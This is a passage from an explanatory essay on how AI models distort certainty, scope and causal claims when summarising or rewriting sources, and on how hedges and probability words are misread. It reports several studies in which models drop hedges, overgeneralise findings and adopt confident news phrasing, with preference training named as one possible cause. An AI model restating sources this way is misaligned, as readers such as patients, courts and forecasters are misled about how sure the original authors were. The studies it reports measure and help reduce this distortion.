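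The two studies also disagree about text rewritten for patients. Du and colleagues found that it lost more of its original certainty levels than summaries for clinicians did. Belem and colleagues found that, for four of five models, simplifying an X-ray sentence for a patient changed its certainty less often than paraphrasing it did. This difference might arise because a single sentence leaves little room to drop or merge conditions, but the comparison tasks also differ, so neither study alone shows that plain language is safe or dangerous.

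Ansari (2026), in *The Slop Paradox*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 450 chest X-ray reports in three ways and counted the hedges before and after. Among the 94 reports that had any hedges, summaries for the patient's record lost an average of 43.7% of them. Standardised reports and teaching examples, which were longer, lost an average of 32.3% and 26.4%. In both of these longer kinds of rewrite, at least half of the reports lost no hedges, so the average comes from a minority that lost many or all of theirs. Finding the hedges intact in one rewrite is therefore weak evidence that the next will keep them.

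Counting hedges by searching for particular words can miss doubt that a rewrite expresses differently. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) describes a scoring program that recorded a loss when "(unconfirmed)" became "pending confirmation". Ansari searched for 18 word patterns, so a rewrite that kept the doubt but changed the wording would also have looked like a failure.

Less is available on legal text, which the lawyer in the nurse's case would care about. Kaliutau cites *Epistemic Erosion* (2026), by Nnamdi, Wang and colleagues, as evidence that model summaries and rewrites can shift certainty in clinical, legal and scientific writing. The paper's subtitle describes the problem as an error class "beyond hallucination". The distinction is useful because an assistant can change how sure a judge sounds without inventing a case or fact.

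### Scope

The scope of a finding often depends on small words. "The nurses who napped reported fewer near-misses" is about particular people in the past, while "Nurses who nap report fewer near-misses" seems to be about nurses in general, now and in future. The second is a generic, a statement about a whole category with no word such as "many" or "75%" to show how much of the category it covers. Generics are also vague, since "Children like sweets" could mean that some, most or all children do.

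Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a result. It may replace a claim about a specified group with a generic one, move a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation. (In the list of six items, the last also changes the speech act.) They classed a text's conclusion as generalised if the text contained any of the three. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The sources were 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones, and 100 full articles.

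The models differed widely in how often they generalised conclusions. The excess is the number of summaries with generalised conclusions minus the number of source abstracts with them, as a percentage of the summaries. It was 69% to 73% for Llama 3.3 70B, depending on the prompt, and 45% to 60% for ChatGPT-4o. Claude models ranged from −1% to 20%, and none differed significantly from the original abstracts. The most common change was from a claim about a specified group to a generic claim.

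Of the original abstracts, 88 of the 100 from general science journals had a generalised conclusion, compared with 20 of the 100 from medical journals. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo produced 141 generalised summaries, 33 more than the 108 originals, and 30 of the extra ones were medical. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 14 more than the originals, all of them medical. These two models seem to have restated medical findings the way general science journals state theirs. The medical authors had followed a stricter norm, though a general science writer might see nothing wrong with the summaries.

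Medical experts had already summarised all 100 of the full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, so the models' summaries could be compared with theirs. The odds that a model's summary had a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's summary, with a 95% interval from 3.06 to 7.70. Odds are p/(1 − p), where p is a probability. If half of the experts' summaries generalised, their odds would be 1 and the models' odds would be 4.85, which corresponds to a probability of 4.85/5.85, or 83%. That is a large increase from 50%, but well short of five times as many. Many readers will take the phrase "nearly five times more likely" in the paper's abstract to be about probabilities.

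The 4.85 figure also covers only the three models that summarized full articles: GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The comparison with experts did not include Claude, which had done best on the abstracts.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that when models broaden a conclusion, they often just loosen the restrictive wording of an abstract. He thinks whether that is a serious failure or a mismatch of genres depends on what abstracts and summaries are for. Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this, saying that generalising is essential to science and that members of the public may reasonably want to know what a result means for them. They judged summaries against the original text and did not assess whether the broader claims were true. But the original text is the right standard for a translation, and a union editor who thinks the finding applies to nurses everywhere can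 still say so in her own voice.

All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones tended to overgeneralise more. GPT-4 Turbo's odds of a generalised conclusion were about 2.6 times those of the original abstracts, while the newer ChatGPT-4o's were 9 times and Llama 3.3's were 39 times. There are some signs that the problem continued in later models. *The summary that ate the caveat* reports that *Loss by Omission*, a March 2026 field test by Ross, found a similar pattern of omissions when ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised a historical source. Omission isn't quite the same fault as overgeneralisation, since it broadens a claim only when the missing detail is a phrase that limited the claim.

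### Causal force

People were overstating causal claims long before language models could. The standard reference is a study of health news by Sumner and colleagues (2014), *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. Kaliutau gives its result for coverage of correlational research, which shows that two things occur together but not that one causes the other. When a university's press release overstated the causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release didn't.

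The odds of exaggeration in the news were 0.81/0.19 when the press release exaggerated and 0.18/0.82 when it didn't, a ratio of about 19. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases misled the reporters. Some findings may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. Still, 18% is a useful baseline for how often human writers add exaggeration when their source is sound. The 81% figure suggests that few reporters corrected exaggeration already in the release. An assistant that restates a study for a newsletter or a law firm is in the press officer's position, and its readers may be no more likely than reporters to look up the original.

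The measurements of language models are poorer here. Belem and colleagues used a model to judge which text states the main finding with more certainty. That should catch a change from "may cause" to "causes". It could easily miss a change from "reported fewer near-misses" to "had fewer near-misses because they napped", since both are flat statements that a reader may find equally confident. The scope study didn't count causal claims either, though some of what it counted implies causation. Its example of a generic, "parental warmth is protective", is also a causal claim, and recommending an action usually presupposes that it will have an effect.

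*Epistemic compression in large language model explanations of the gut–liver axis* examined how models explain the links between gut and liver disease, where causation is hard to establish. The main risk it found was "premature closure rather than isolated factual error", meaning that the explanations treated open questions as settled. The models were explaining a field from memory rather than restating a text supplied by the user, so this can't show how often a rewrite turns an association into a cause. For the nurses' study, it would be prudent to check every verb by hand, because "cuts", "lowers", "protects" and "helps" all imply that the nap caused the effect, while the researchers suspected the commutes.

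### Instructions to preserve strength

Asking a model to be accurate can make it overgeneralise more. Peters and Chin-Yee had ChatGPT-4o summarise 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had generalised conclusions. With a simple request, 65 of the summaries had generalised conclusions, and with a prompt to avoid inaccuracies, 80 did. Across all the models that received it, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Another prompt, which told models to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference.

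Instructions work better when they name what the model should preserve. Du and colleagues told models to rely only on the source, add no new diagnoses, and keep hedged statements hedged. This raised the share of conditions stated with the right level of certainty by 7 to 19 percentage points. The best result, from Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries for clinicians, was still only 62.5%. Rewrites for patients improved less.

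Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for the scientific sentences: keep the meaning, do not invent unsupported content, and do not shift the certainty of the original. Together, the instructions lowered the average distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two made increases and decreases in certainty less frequent by about the same proportion, so increases remained more common. Only the third removed that imbalance.

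Removing the tilt does not make each rewrite accurate. Suppose that 40 out of 100 rewrites change the certainty of a claim, 20 upwards and 20 downwards. The average change could be zero, and a study that reported only the average would not show these errors. But each person reads one rewrite, and two in five of them would get a claim that was stronger or weaker than the author's. This might matter little to a forecaster who averages over hundreds of restated claims. It would matter more to the judge in the nurse's case, who has one claim to consider and would not be helped by an opposite error in another case.

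Changing the form of the source may help more than adding another instruction. Kwon studied the notes that AI agents keep in memory and compress to save space. He wrote each of 60 claims in two forms, with the same doubt stated either in a bracketed aside or in a labelled field such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". Two models then compressed the notes, along with unrelated ones, into very few words. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed aside longer had no effect. Restoring lost doubts in brackets didn't help either, because the next round of compression removed them again.

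A labelled note about the nurses might have separate lines for the claim, the study it came from, the two-year period and a label marking the commutes as a conjecture. An assistant could write the newsletter item from that note and keep the note for the next rewrite. However, the effect was weakest for claims on which sources disagreed, where a single field has to hold two views. Kwon also tested compression for a machine's own use, where the text can read like a form. A newsletter item has to be in prose, so the assistant could still lose the doubt when it converts the note.

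Reviewers need the source to check a rewrite, and Kaliutau recommends showing them the original words next to the edited sentence. Leaving the check to another model is riskier, because model judges may be more likely to approve a changed claim when the surrounding prose has changed too.

### Temperature

Two of the studies seem to give opposite advice about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns each possible next token a probability. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable token, while at higher temperatures it sometimes picks a less probable one.

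Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and suggest lower temperatures as a remedy. Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion was 9% to 20% higher at temperature 0 than at 1, mostly because rewrites raised certainty more often. The studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they differ in almost every respect, including the models, the lengths of the texts and what counts as an error.

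Simple arithmetic shows how both could be right. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model rewriting a sentence uses "show" 60% of the time and the hedge "suggest" 40% of the time. At temperature 0 it always writes "show" and loses the hedge. Now suppose that a summary contains five results, each with an independent 20% chance of becoming a generic at temperature 1. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. At temperature 0 none of them does, because the model always picks the more likely wording. Temperature 0 therefore helps if that wording is faithful and hurts if it isn't.

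Neither study tested this explanation. Until a study varies the temperature and measures both certainty and scope in the same rewrites, there is no good reason to recommend a temperature of zero as a general safeguard. Many people who use an assistant through an app also can't change the setting.

Choosing a model by reputation has a similar problem. In Stuff (2025), the team that ran the scope study advises researchers who want summaries to favour models like Claude, which was the most accurate in its tests. But Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 74.8% of the scientific findings it rewrote as news, almost the highest rate in the certainty study. Haiku is smaller than some of the models in the scope study, and the tasks differ, so this doesn't refute the advice, but it does mean that a good record on scope doesn't guarantee accuracy about certainty.

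### Why claims drift

Compression probably contributes to the loss of hedges, since they take up space and a shorter text has to leave something out. Ansari's shortest rewrites lost the most hedging, and Kwon's notes lost expressions of doubt under severe length limits. But the standardised reports and teaching examples in Ansari's study were on average about four times as long as the originals and still lost between a quarter and a third of their hedges. Belem and colleagues compared outputs of matched length and found that differences in length did not fully explain the rise in certainty. A user therefore can't rely on asking for a longer version alone to preserve the hedges.

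Another idea is that models strengthen claims they "believe" and weaken claims they don't, which would mean an assistant was correcting its sources without saying so. Belem and colleagues asked the models how strongly they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, which is close to zero and in the opposite direction from what this idea predicts. The result leaves the idea without support but doesn't rule it out completely, because the models' answers may be a poor measure of whatever drives their rewriting.

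The case for genre habits is stronger. Science journalism favours confident verbs, radiologists have conventions for grading their doubt, and a model trained on both may imitate whichever genre the prompt suggests. This fits the higher distortion in news rewriting, where Claude Haiku and Gemini adopted openings like "Scientists have" and verbs like "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept "We find" and "Our results show", and it had the lowest distortion rate. It also fits the finding that older GPT models gave medical findings the broader scope usual in general science journals. But genre can't explain everything, because certainty also changed in plain paraphrases, where the prompt asked for no new genre. Another possible explanation for the low rates in X-ray reports is that a model has never read about the particular patient, so it has no familiar, more confident version of the sentence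 to reproduce.

Preference training is the remaining possible cause. Developers train models on human judgements of which answers are better, and people may prefer answers that sound decisive. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues that compared models at different stages of training. When answering questions, models began to favour confident wording after preference training, and the people whose ratings were used in that training had marked down expressions of uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a similar finding by Ulmer and colleagues, that models prioritise helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing doubt.

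Both findings are about how models express themselves, whereas a rewrite has to preserve someone else's doubt. Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the level of certainty in a short clinical passage, and it was right 78.4% of the time. When the same model summarised or rewrote clinical documents with no special instruction, it kept the right level for fewer than half of the conditions it mentioned. Since the model could usually recognise a hedge, this suggests that the losses come from what it prioritises when it writes. Preference training might well affect those priorities, but so might the text the model first learned from. To separate the two, researchers could give the same rewriting task to one model before and after its preference training.

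## When the same hedge means different things to different readers

Even if an assistant copies every hedge in a source, its readers might misjudge how sure the author was. For example, many radiologists report breast scans using BI-RADS, a set of categories from the American College of Radiology, in which "probably benign" means the chance of cancer is no more than 2%. A patient who takes "probably" to mean a 75% chance will think she has a 25% chance of cancer.

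The words an author uses to express doubt can lead a reader to infer a different level of confidence than the author intended. If the assistant keeps the radiologist's phrase "probably benign", this patient will overestimate her risk more than tenfold. If it instead writes "very unlikely to be cancer (a 2% chance at most)", she will get the risk about right. The second version is better because a faithful translation has to preserve how sure the author claims to be. Her next doctor may also need the official phrase, and there is usually room for both.

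### Official scales

Intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when a US estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds that meant. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls answering that his own odds were 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording with him, he found that they had worked on the text for weeks without noticing that they disagreed about its main conclusion. Their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

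Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied five phrases to numerical odds. Several other organisations now have similar tables. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses the scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that has since had minor amendments, gives American analysts a scale. British analysts use the "Probability Yardstick" in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

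| Term | Kent's table | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very likely" or "highly likely" | 87–99% | 90–100% | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| "likely" | 63–87% | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| "unlikely" | 20–40% | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25–35% |

Only probabilities from 66% to 75% count as "likely" on all four scales. Suppose an assistant copies "likely" from an IPCC report into a briefing for British officials who know their own yardstick. The IPCC's "likely" includes an 85% chance, which the officials would call "highly likely", and excludes a 60% chance, which they would call "likely". By the situation test, the copied word is therefore both too strong and too weak. "Very likely" is no better, because the IPCC's range for it begins about where the British range for "highly likely" ends.

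Janzwood points out in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC hadn't updated the framework behind its scale since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently. The IPCC kept the scale's ranges for its sixth assessment. The seventh is unfinished, and the IPCC (2026) scheduled the first expert review of its physical science volume for August to October 2026.

An author who belongs to one of these organisations may not be using its scale. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments reports that only a tiny percentage used the official American framework. The IPCC prints its calibrated terms in italics, which makes it easier to check whether a word is being used on the scale. An assistant that pastes an IPCC sentence as plain text removes the only sign that "likely" has a defined meaning there.

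"High confidence" can also be misread. A forecaster will probably take it to mean a high probability, but Mastrandrea and colleagues use "confidence" for the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, and warn against reading it as a probability. For example, one can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An ODNI directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but according to the National Intelligence University, analysts have struggled to apply the directive because it never defined confidence levels.

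### How readers interpret the words

Kent called the colleagues who disliked his table "poets", but admitted that they had one strong argument, which was that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and those readers would miss the precision in the wording. Experiments have largely confirmed this.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them altered. The volunteers estimated what probability the report's authors had in mind. One group had no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's table at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)".

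A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the text, the median estimate for "very likely" was 86%, below the IPCC's minimum. The medians for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were both 33%, so the typical reader treated the two phrases as equivalent. With numbers in the text, the median for "very likely" rose to 90% and the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%. The share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges dropped from 53% to 41%. Letting readers consult the table also helped, but much less.

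The results for the low terms deserve some caution because three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, as in "very unlikely that hot extremes ... will not continue", which may have confused some readers. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. They also found no consistent link between people's estimates and their attitudes to climate change, which suggests that sceptics weren't simply lowering their estimates.

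*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, found the pull towards 50% well beyond Illinois, in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports almost 11,000 responses, with the same pattern in every sample. Most people placed "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. *Lost in translation?* compared two of the publics involved and found that Chinese readers strayed much further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers did, and varied more among themselves.

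One remedy would be to redraw the ranges to match ordinary speech. Budescu and his colleagues did this using answers from Americans, then checked the new ranges against the readings of Australians and Britons. About 40% of those readings fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones, so most still fell outside.

Printing the number next to the original word works for both climate scientists and the public, and Budescu and colleagues recommend it. They also suggest narrowing the range where the evidence allows, so that one finding is "likely (66%–85%)" and another "likely (80%–90%)". If an assistant instead changed "very likely" to "almost certain" because the public reads the phrase as weaker than intended, it would mislead any climate scientist who read the text.

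Some hedges don't correspond to a stable number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a synthesis by Mosteller and Youtz of 20 studies covering 52 expressions, in which different populations broadly agreed on most words but not on "possible". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people have used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives an average of 46%, and the same table lists "not possible" at 10%. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed professionals in the intelligence world and found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions.

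*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites experiments in which people inferred a higher probability from the same expression when the event was common or when its consequences were severe. A nurse may therefore take "you may crash" to mean a higher chance than "you may miss your exit", even if the author meant the same chance by both.

### How language models interpret and use them

Language models give probability words roughly the same numbers as people do, but a model's own estimate of how probable a statement is distorts its reading of the speaker's confidence. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites earlier research showing that this bias is much larger in models than in people. When a user asks what an author meant by "likely", a model may give a lower number than the author intended because it rates the claim itself as improbable, and the user will take that number for the author's.

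Models are also inconsistent in using such words for their own uncertainty. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions, allowing for the possibility that a model uses "perhaps" in an unusual but consistent way. To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, Liu and Cohan had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If one in ten did, the confidence was 0.9. For each model and set of questions, they averaged the confidence over every sentence containing a given phrase, such as "I think", to get the confidence that went with that phrase.

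If a model used a marker such as "probably" consistently, the average confidence that went with it on one set of questions would predict the model's confidence when using that marker on another. GPT-5's typical error was 0.11 when the new questions came from the same set and 0.26 when they came from a different one. So if "probably" went with a confidence of 0.70 on history questions, a typical error would put it at 0.44 or 0.96 on medical ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but all its markers went with nearly the same level of confidence, which makes them easy to predict but not very informative.

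Most models ranked their markers in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better. For now, an assistant that adds its own estimate to a translated argument should give a number, because its "probably" may not mean the same thing from one question to the next.

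A promising approach is to express confidence as a number before choosing the words. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model to attach an accurate confidence score to each sentence it writes. Another model then rewrites the answer with hedges that match the scores and suit the audience. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) also chooses hedges to match the model's confidence, using a meta-analysis of how people understand 35 common expressions. Both methods express a model's confidence in its own answers. An assistant translating someone else's argument would have to get the number from the author or the author's community, and could then word the hedge separately for each reader.

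### Hedges that don't express a probability

Academic writers often hedge out of politeness. "It may be worth revisiting Smith's assumption" usually means that Smith was wrong. James Watson and Francis Crick began their 1953 paper on DNA with "We wish to suggest a structure", but the word "suggest" is a poor guide to their confidence. They stated their real reservation later, writing that the structure "must be regarded as unproved" until someone had checked it against more exact results. An assistant restating such a paper should judge the authors' confidence from the passage where they discuss the evidence directly.

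In radiology, a hedge may mean that several diagnoses remain possible. Belem and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray report that listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one of several possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone. A model's paraphrase attributed the space to COPD. Restoring "possibly" would fix only part of the error, since the reader also needs to know that the radiologist had other explanations in mind. "Cannot exclude pneumonia" is even harder to interpret, because it may be a warning or may mean only that the image wasn't clear enough to tell, and the phrase alone doesn't show which.

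On LessWrong, writers often begin a post with a line such as "Epistemic status: speculative, written in an afternoon". The note describes how much work went into the post and how seriously to take everything in it, though individual sentences may be blunt. If an assistant relays one of those sentences to a newspaper reader without the note, a guess becomes an assertion, even though the sentence itself has lost no hedge.

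To other readers, hedging sounds evasive. The UK Government discourages analysts from writing that "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because "might" hints at a judgement without making it clear. Kent called this fudging. In an American civil case, an expert who will say only that fatigue "may" have caused a crash gives little help to a claimant, who has to show that it probably did. The nurse's lawyer will be tempted to ask for a firmer verb. The assistant can instead state the doubt plainly by writing, "The researchers name shorter commutes as a possible reason for the difference, and they do not estimate how likely it is." That sentence is direct and doesn't change how unsure the researchers were.

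### A number for the forecasting forum

The forecaster wants the probability that napping prevents near-misses. The study gives no probability, and the closest it comes is the word "possibly", in "possibly because they had shorter commutes".

It's tempting to look up "possible", find 46%, and subtract it from 100% to get a 54% chance that the nap works. Let C be the claim that shorter commutes explain the whole difference, and N the claim that napping prevents near-misses. If C is true, the study gives no sign of any effect of napping, so suppose for simplicity that C and N can't both hold. Then

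P(N) ≤ 1 − P(C)

and 54% is a ceiling. The true figure could be much lower, because chance or faulty memory might also explain the difference. The ceiling itself is unreliable. If "possibly" can mean anything from 17% to 89%, the ceiling lies anywhere from 83% down to 11%. And if the authors meant that commutes explain only part of the difference, C and N are compatible and there is no ceiling at all.

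A writer who says "possibly" may not have a number in mind. Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for things that are neither certain nor ruled out and whose odds nobody can estimate, and he listed "may" and "might" as synonyms. Similarly, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. Turning "possibly" into 46% or 50% would present a lack of knowledge as roughly even odds.

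The assistant could keep the hedge and explain it: "The authors say that shorter commutes may be the reason. They give no probability for this, and 'may' here doesn't mean 50%." This is faithful if the explanation describes the source accurately. It's a sensible default because it requires no guesswork, but the forecaster still has no number.

Giving a range is more useful, provided that it's clear whose range it is. When the author was using a published scale, the assistant can simply report it, as in "likely (66–100% on the IPCC's scale)". Without a scale, a range may be a guess about what the authors meant or an estimate of whether the nap works, and those are different quantities. The forecaster asked about the nap, so the assistant might add this below the rendering:

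> My own estimate, which is not in the study, is a 50% to 80% chance that napping before the drive reduces near-misses among nurses like these. I think a benefit is more likely than not because short naps are known to reduce sleepiness. I'm not more confident because the nappers may have had shorter drives and the nurses reported their own near-misses.

This is faithful because nobody could mistake the estimate for the authors' own, and the reasons give forum members something to dispute. If the forum scores forecasts and needs a single figure, the assistant can offer 65% on the same terms. Writing "the study suggests a 65% chance" would be unfaithful even if 65% turned out to be a good forecast.

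The assistant could also draft a question for the user to send to the author. The question should specify a precise event, since Budescu and colleagues warn that people may disagree about a probability because they have different events in mind. "Does napping help?" is too vague, but an author could put a number on "Would a twenty-minute nap before driving home cut the rate of near-misses by at least 5% among nurses like yours?" The assistant can faithfully include the reply in its rendering if it presents the reply as a later statement by one author. Kent's colleagues had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" but meant different odds by it, so a lead author's 30% may not be what the co-authors meant by "possibly". If the author declines to give a number, the assistant should tell the forum that instead.

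### Adding doubt to a firm claim

An assistant that has learned to be careful with hedges may start adding ones that the original lacks. This also distorts the argument, because "may be so" is a weaker claim than "is so".

Mastrandrea and colleagues let IPCC authors state a finding as fact, with no qualifier, when the evidence is overwhelming. Leaving out the hedge is a deliberate judgement, and an assistant that adds "some scientists believe" or "research suggests" hides it. This may badly mislead readers, who already interpret such words as closer to 50% than intended. Suppose a finding is 99% certain and the assistant writes "very likely" to be on the safe side. Many readers will take that to mean about 70%, and so think the chance of error is 30% rather than 1%. Budescu and colleagues note that some critics of the IPCC use its uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss its findings altogether,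 and an unnecessary hedge gives them another excuse to do so.

Members of the forecasting forum like to see a confidence level on every claim, so an assistant adapting a text for them might attach "90%" to each flat statement, although the author expressed no such doubt. "100%" would also be wrong, since people who state a fact plainly seldom mean that no evidence could change their minds. The assistant can accurately describe such a claim as "stated without qualification."

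In the nurses' case, "Nurses who napped may have reported fewer near-misses" sounds more scientific than the original, but it casts doubt on a count the researchers already had. Only the effect of the nap is uncertain, and an assistant that hedges the whole sentence makes that harder for the forecaster to see.

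## Words and concepts that have no exact counterpart

Words other than hedges may also mean different things to readers and authors. Translators call a word a "false friend" if it looks familiar in another language but means something else, such as the German *Gift*, which means "poison". Communities that share a language also have false friends, which are harder to notice because an assistant can copy the word and the sentence will still read naturally.

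### False friends

Medical researchers would normally call the nurses' result "significant". If napping had no connection with near-misses, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 2.5% of such studies, which is below the usual cutoff of 5%. But a nurse who reads about "a significant drop in near-misses" in the union newsletter will expect a drop large enough to matter.

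A fifth is probably large enough to matter, so the misreading would do little harm here. But if the study had followed 41,200 nurses, and those who napped had reported only 2% fewer near-misses, the result would also be significant, because a study of that size can detect a tiny difference. Copying the word would then make the claim too strong by the situation test. If the study had instead followed 103 nurses and found the same reduction of a fifth, chance would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time. The researchers would then report "no significant difference", and the newsletter might tell readers that naps don't help.

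In the newsletter, the assistant can replace "statistically significant" with "about a fifth fewer near-misses, a bigger difference than chance alone would usually produce". In the version for the court, it should keep the term and explain it, because the expert witnesses will use it.

"Bias" could cause more trouble in court. An epidemiologist who says the nurses' study is open to recall bias means that the nurses who napped may have remembered fewer of their near-misses, but a lawyer may think the researchers had a grudge or a financial stake. "Theory" can mean a well-tested explanation to a biologist and a suspicion to a detective, while a trial lawyer's "theory of the case" is the account of events the lawyer will argue for. Economists often call people rational if their choices are consistent with one another, so they may call a gambler who is steadily ruining himself rational, though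 most other people would not.

Even specialists in one field can misunderstand one another in this way. In *The Communality of Interepistemic Translation*, Robinson gives the example of "equivalence" in translation studies. For Juliane House, it is a stable match in meaning between two texts, while Nida's dynamic equivalence depends on how readers respond. Anthony Pym takes it to mean equal value, which can change as prices do. For Gideon Toury, any text that people accept as a translation counts as equivalent to its source.

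Robinson also runs into a false friend while discussing Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that words which cause no difficulty can be "homophonically translated". To a translation scholar, this means imitating the sounds of the original, which makes no sense in Kuhn's sentence, so Robinson has to guess what Kuhn meant. But the philosopher W. V. Quine, whose work Kuhn knew well, used "homophonic" for a translation that repeats the speaker's own word.

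### Knowing how to ski

A true sentence can become false in translation even when a dictionary pairs the phrases correctly. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a survey about the phrase "knows how to". In one story, a person who has never skied studies skiing from textbooks and videos. Only 19% of English speakers said this person knows how to ski, compared with 68% of Japanese speakers. In another, a person gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any training. Here 79% of English speakers said the person knows how to sing well, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers. English speakers seem to go by whether the person can do it, and Japanese speakers by whether the person has learned how it is done.

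The researchers translated such sentences in both directions with DeepL and ChatGPT-4o, and "knows how to" came back unchanged, with minor exceptions. They conclude that the two phrases are correct translations of each other, even though a sentence using one can be true when its translation is false. They attribute the disagreement to language because a cultural explanation would require two large, opposing effects.

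A multilingual assistant could give the same answer in every language, or the answer that speakers of each language would give. When Mizumoto and colleagues tested four chatbots in 2024, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3 answered "no" to nearly all the questions about physical skills, in both languages. Copilot mostly agreed with the speakers of each language. It ran on the same underlying model as ChatGPT, so the difference probably came from how the two companies modified the model afterwards. But when the researchers pointed out Copilot's conflicting answers, it treated them as an error. The researchers asked each question only five or ten times, and these chatbots are now out of date, so the results are weak evidence of what current assistants do.

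Suppose the hospital in the nurse's lawsuit argues that she "knew how to recognise drowsiness" because she had watched a training video. A literal Japanese translation would be easier to agree with than the English original. The assistant can avoid this by writing that she "had watched a video about recognising drowsiness". It should keep the literal phrase if the text is about what counts as knowing how.

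### Incommensurability

When a word is a false friend, the assistant can usually choose another. Restating a claim is harder when the receiving community doesn't have the concept at all.

Kuhn came across this problem as a graduate student in the 1940s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. Passages in Aristotle's physics looked like nonsense to him, and he couldn't believe that Aristotle had written nonsense. They made sense once he realised that the word translated as "motion" covered many kinds of change, including growth and decay. Kuhn later called two theories "incommensurable" when there was no common language into which both could be fully translated. He took the term from mathematics, where it describes quantities that have no common measure.

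Ptolemy's astronomy shows why swapping one word is not enough. In it, the sun was a planet, the earth was not, and the planets circled the earth, so "Planets orbit the sun" is incoherent in Ptolemy's vocabulary. Adding the Copernican sense of "planet" doesn't help, because the sun would then belong to two incompatible classes that obey different laws.

In 1962, Kuhn used "incommensurable" for broad differences between whole scientific traditions, including their methods and problems. He later narrowed it to failures of translation within small groups of interlinked terms, but also applied it to neighbouring specialties that exist at the same time. An assistant is much more likely to deal with these specialties than with abandoned theories such as Ptolemy's astronomy.

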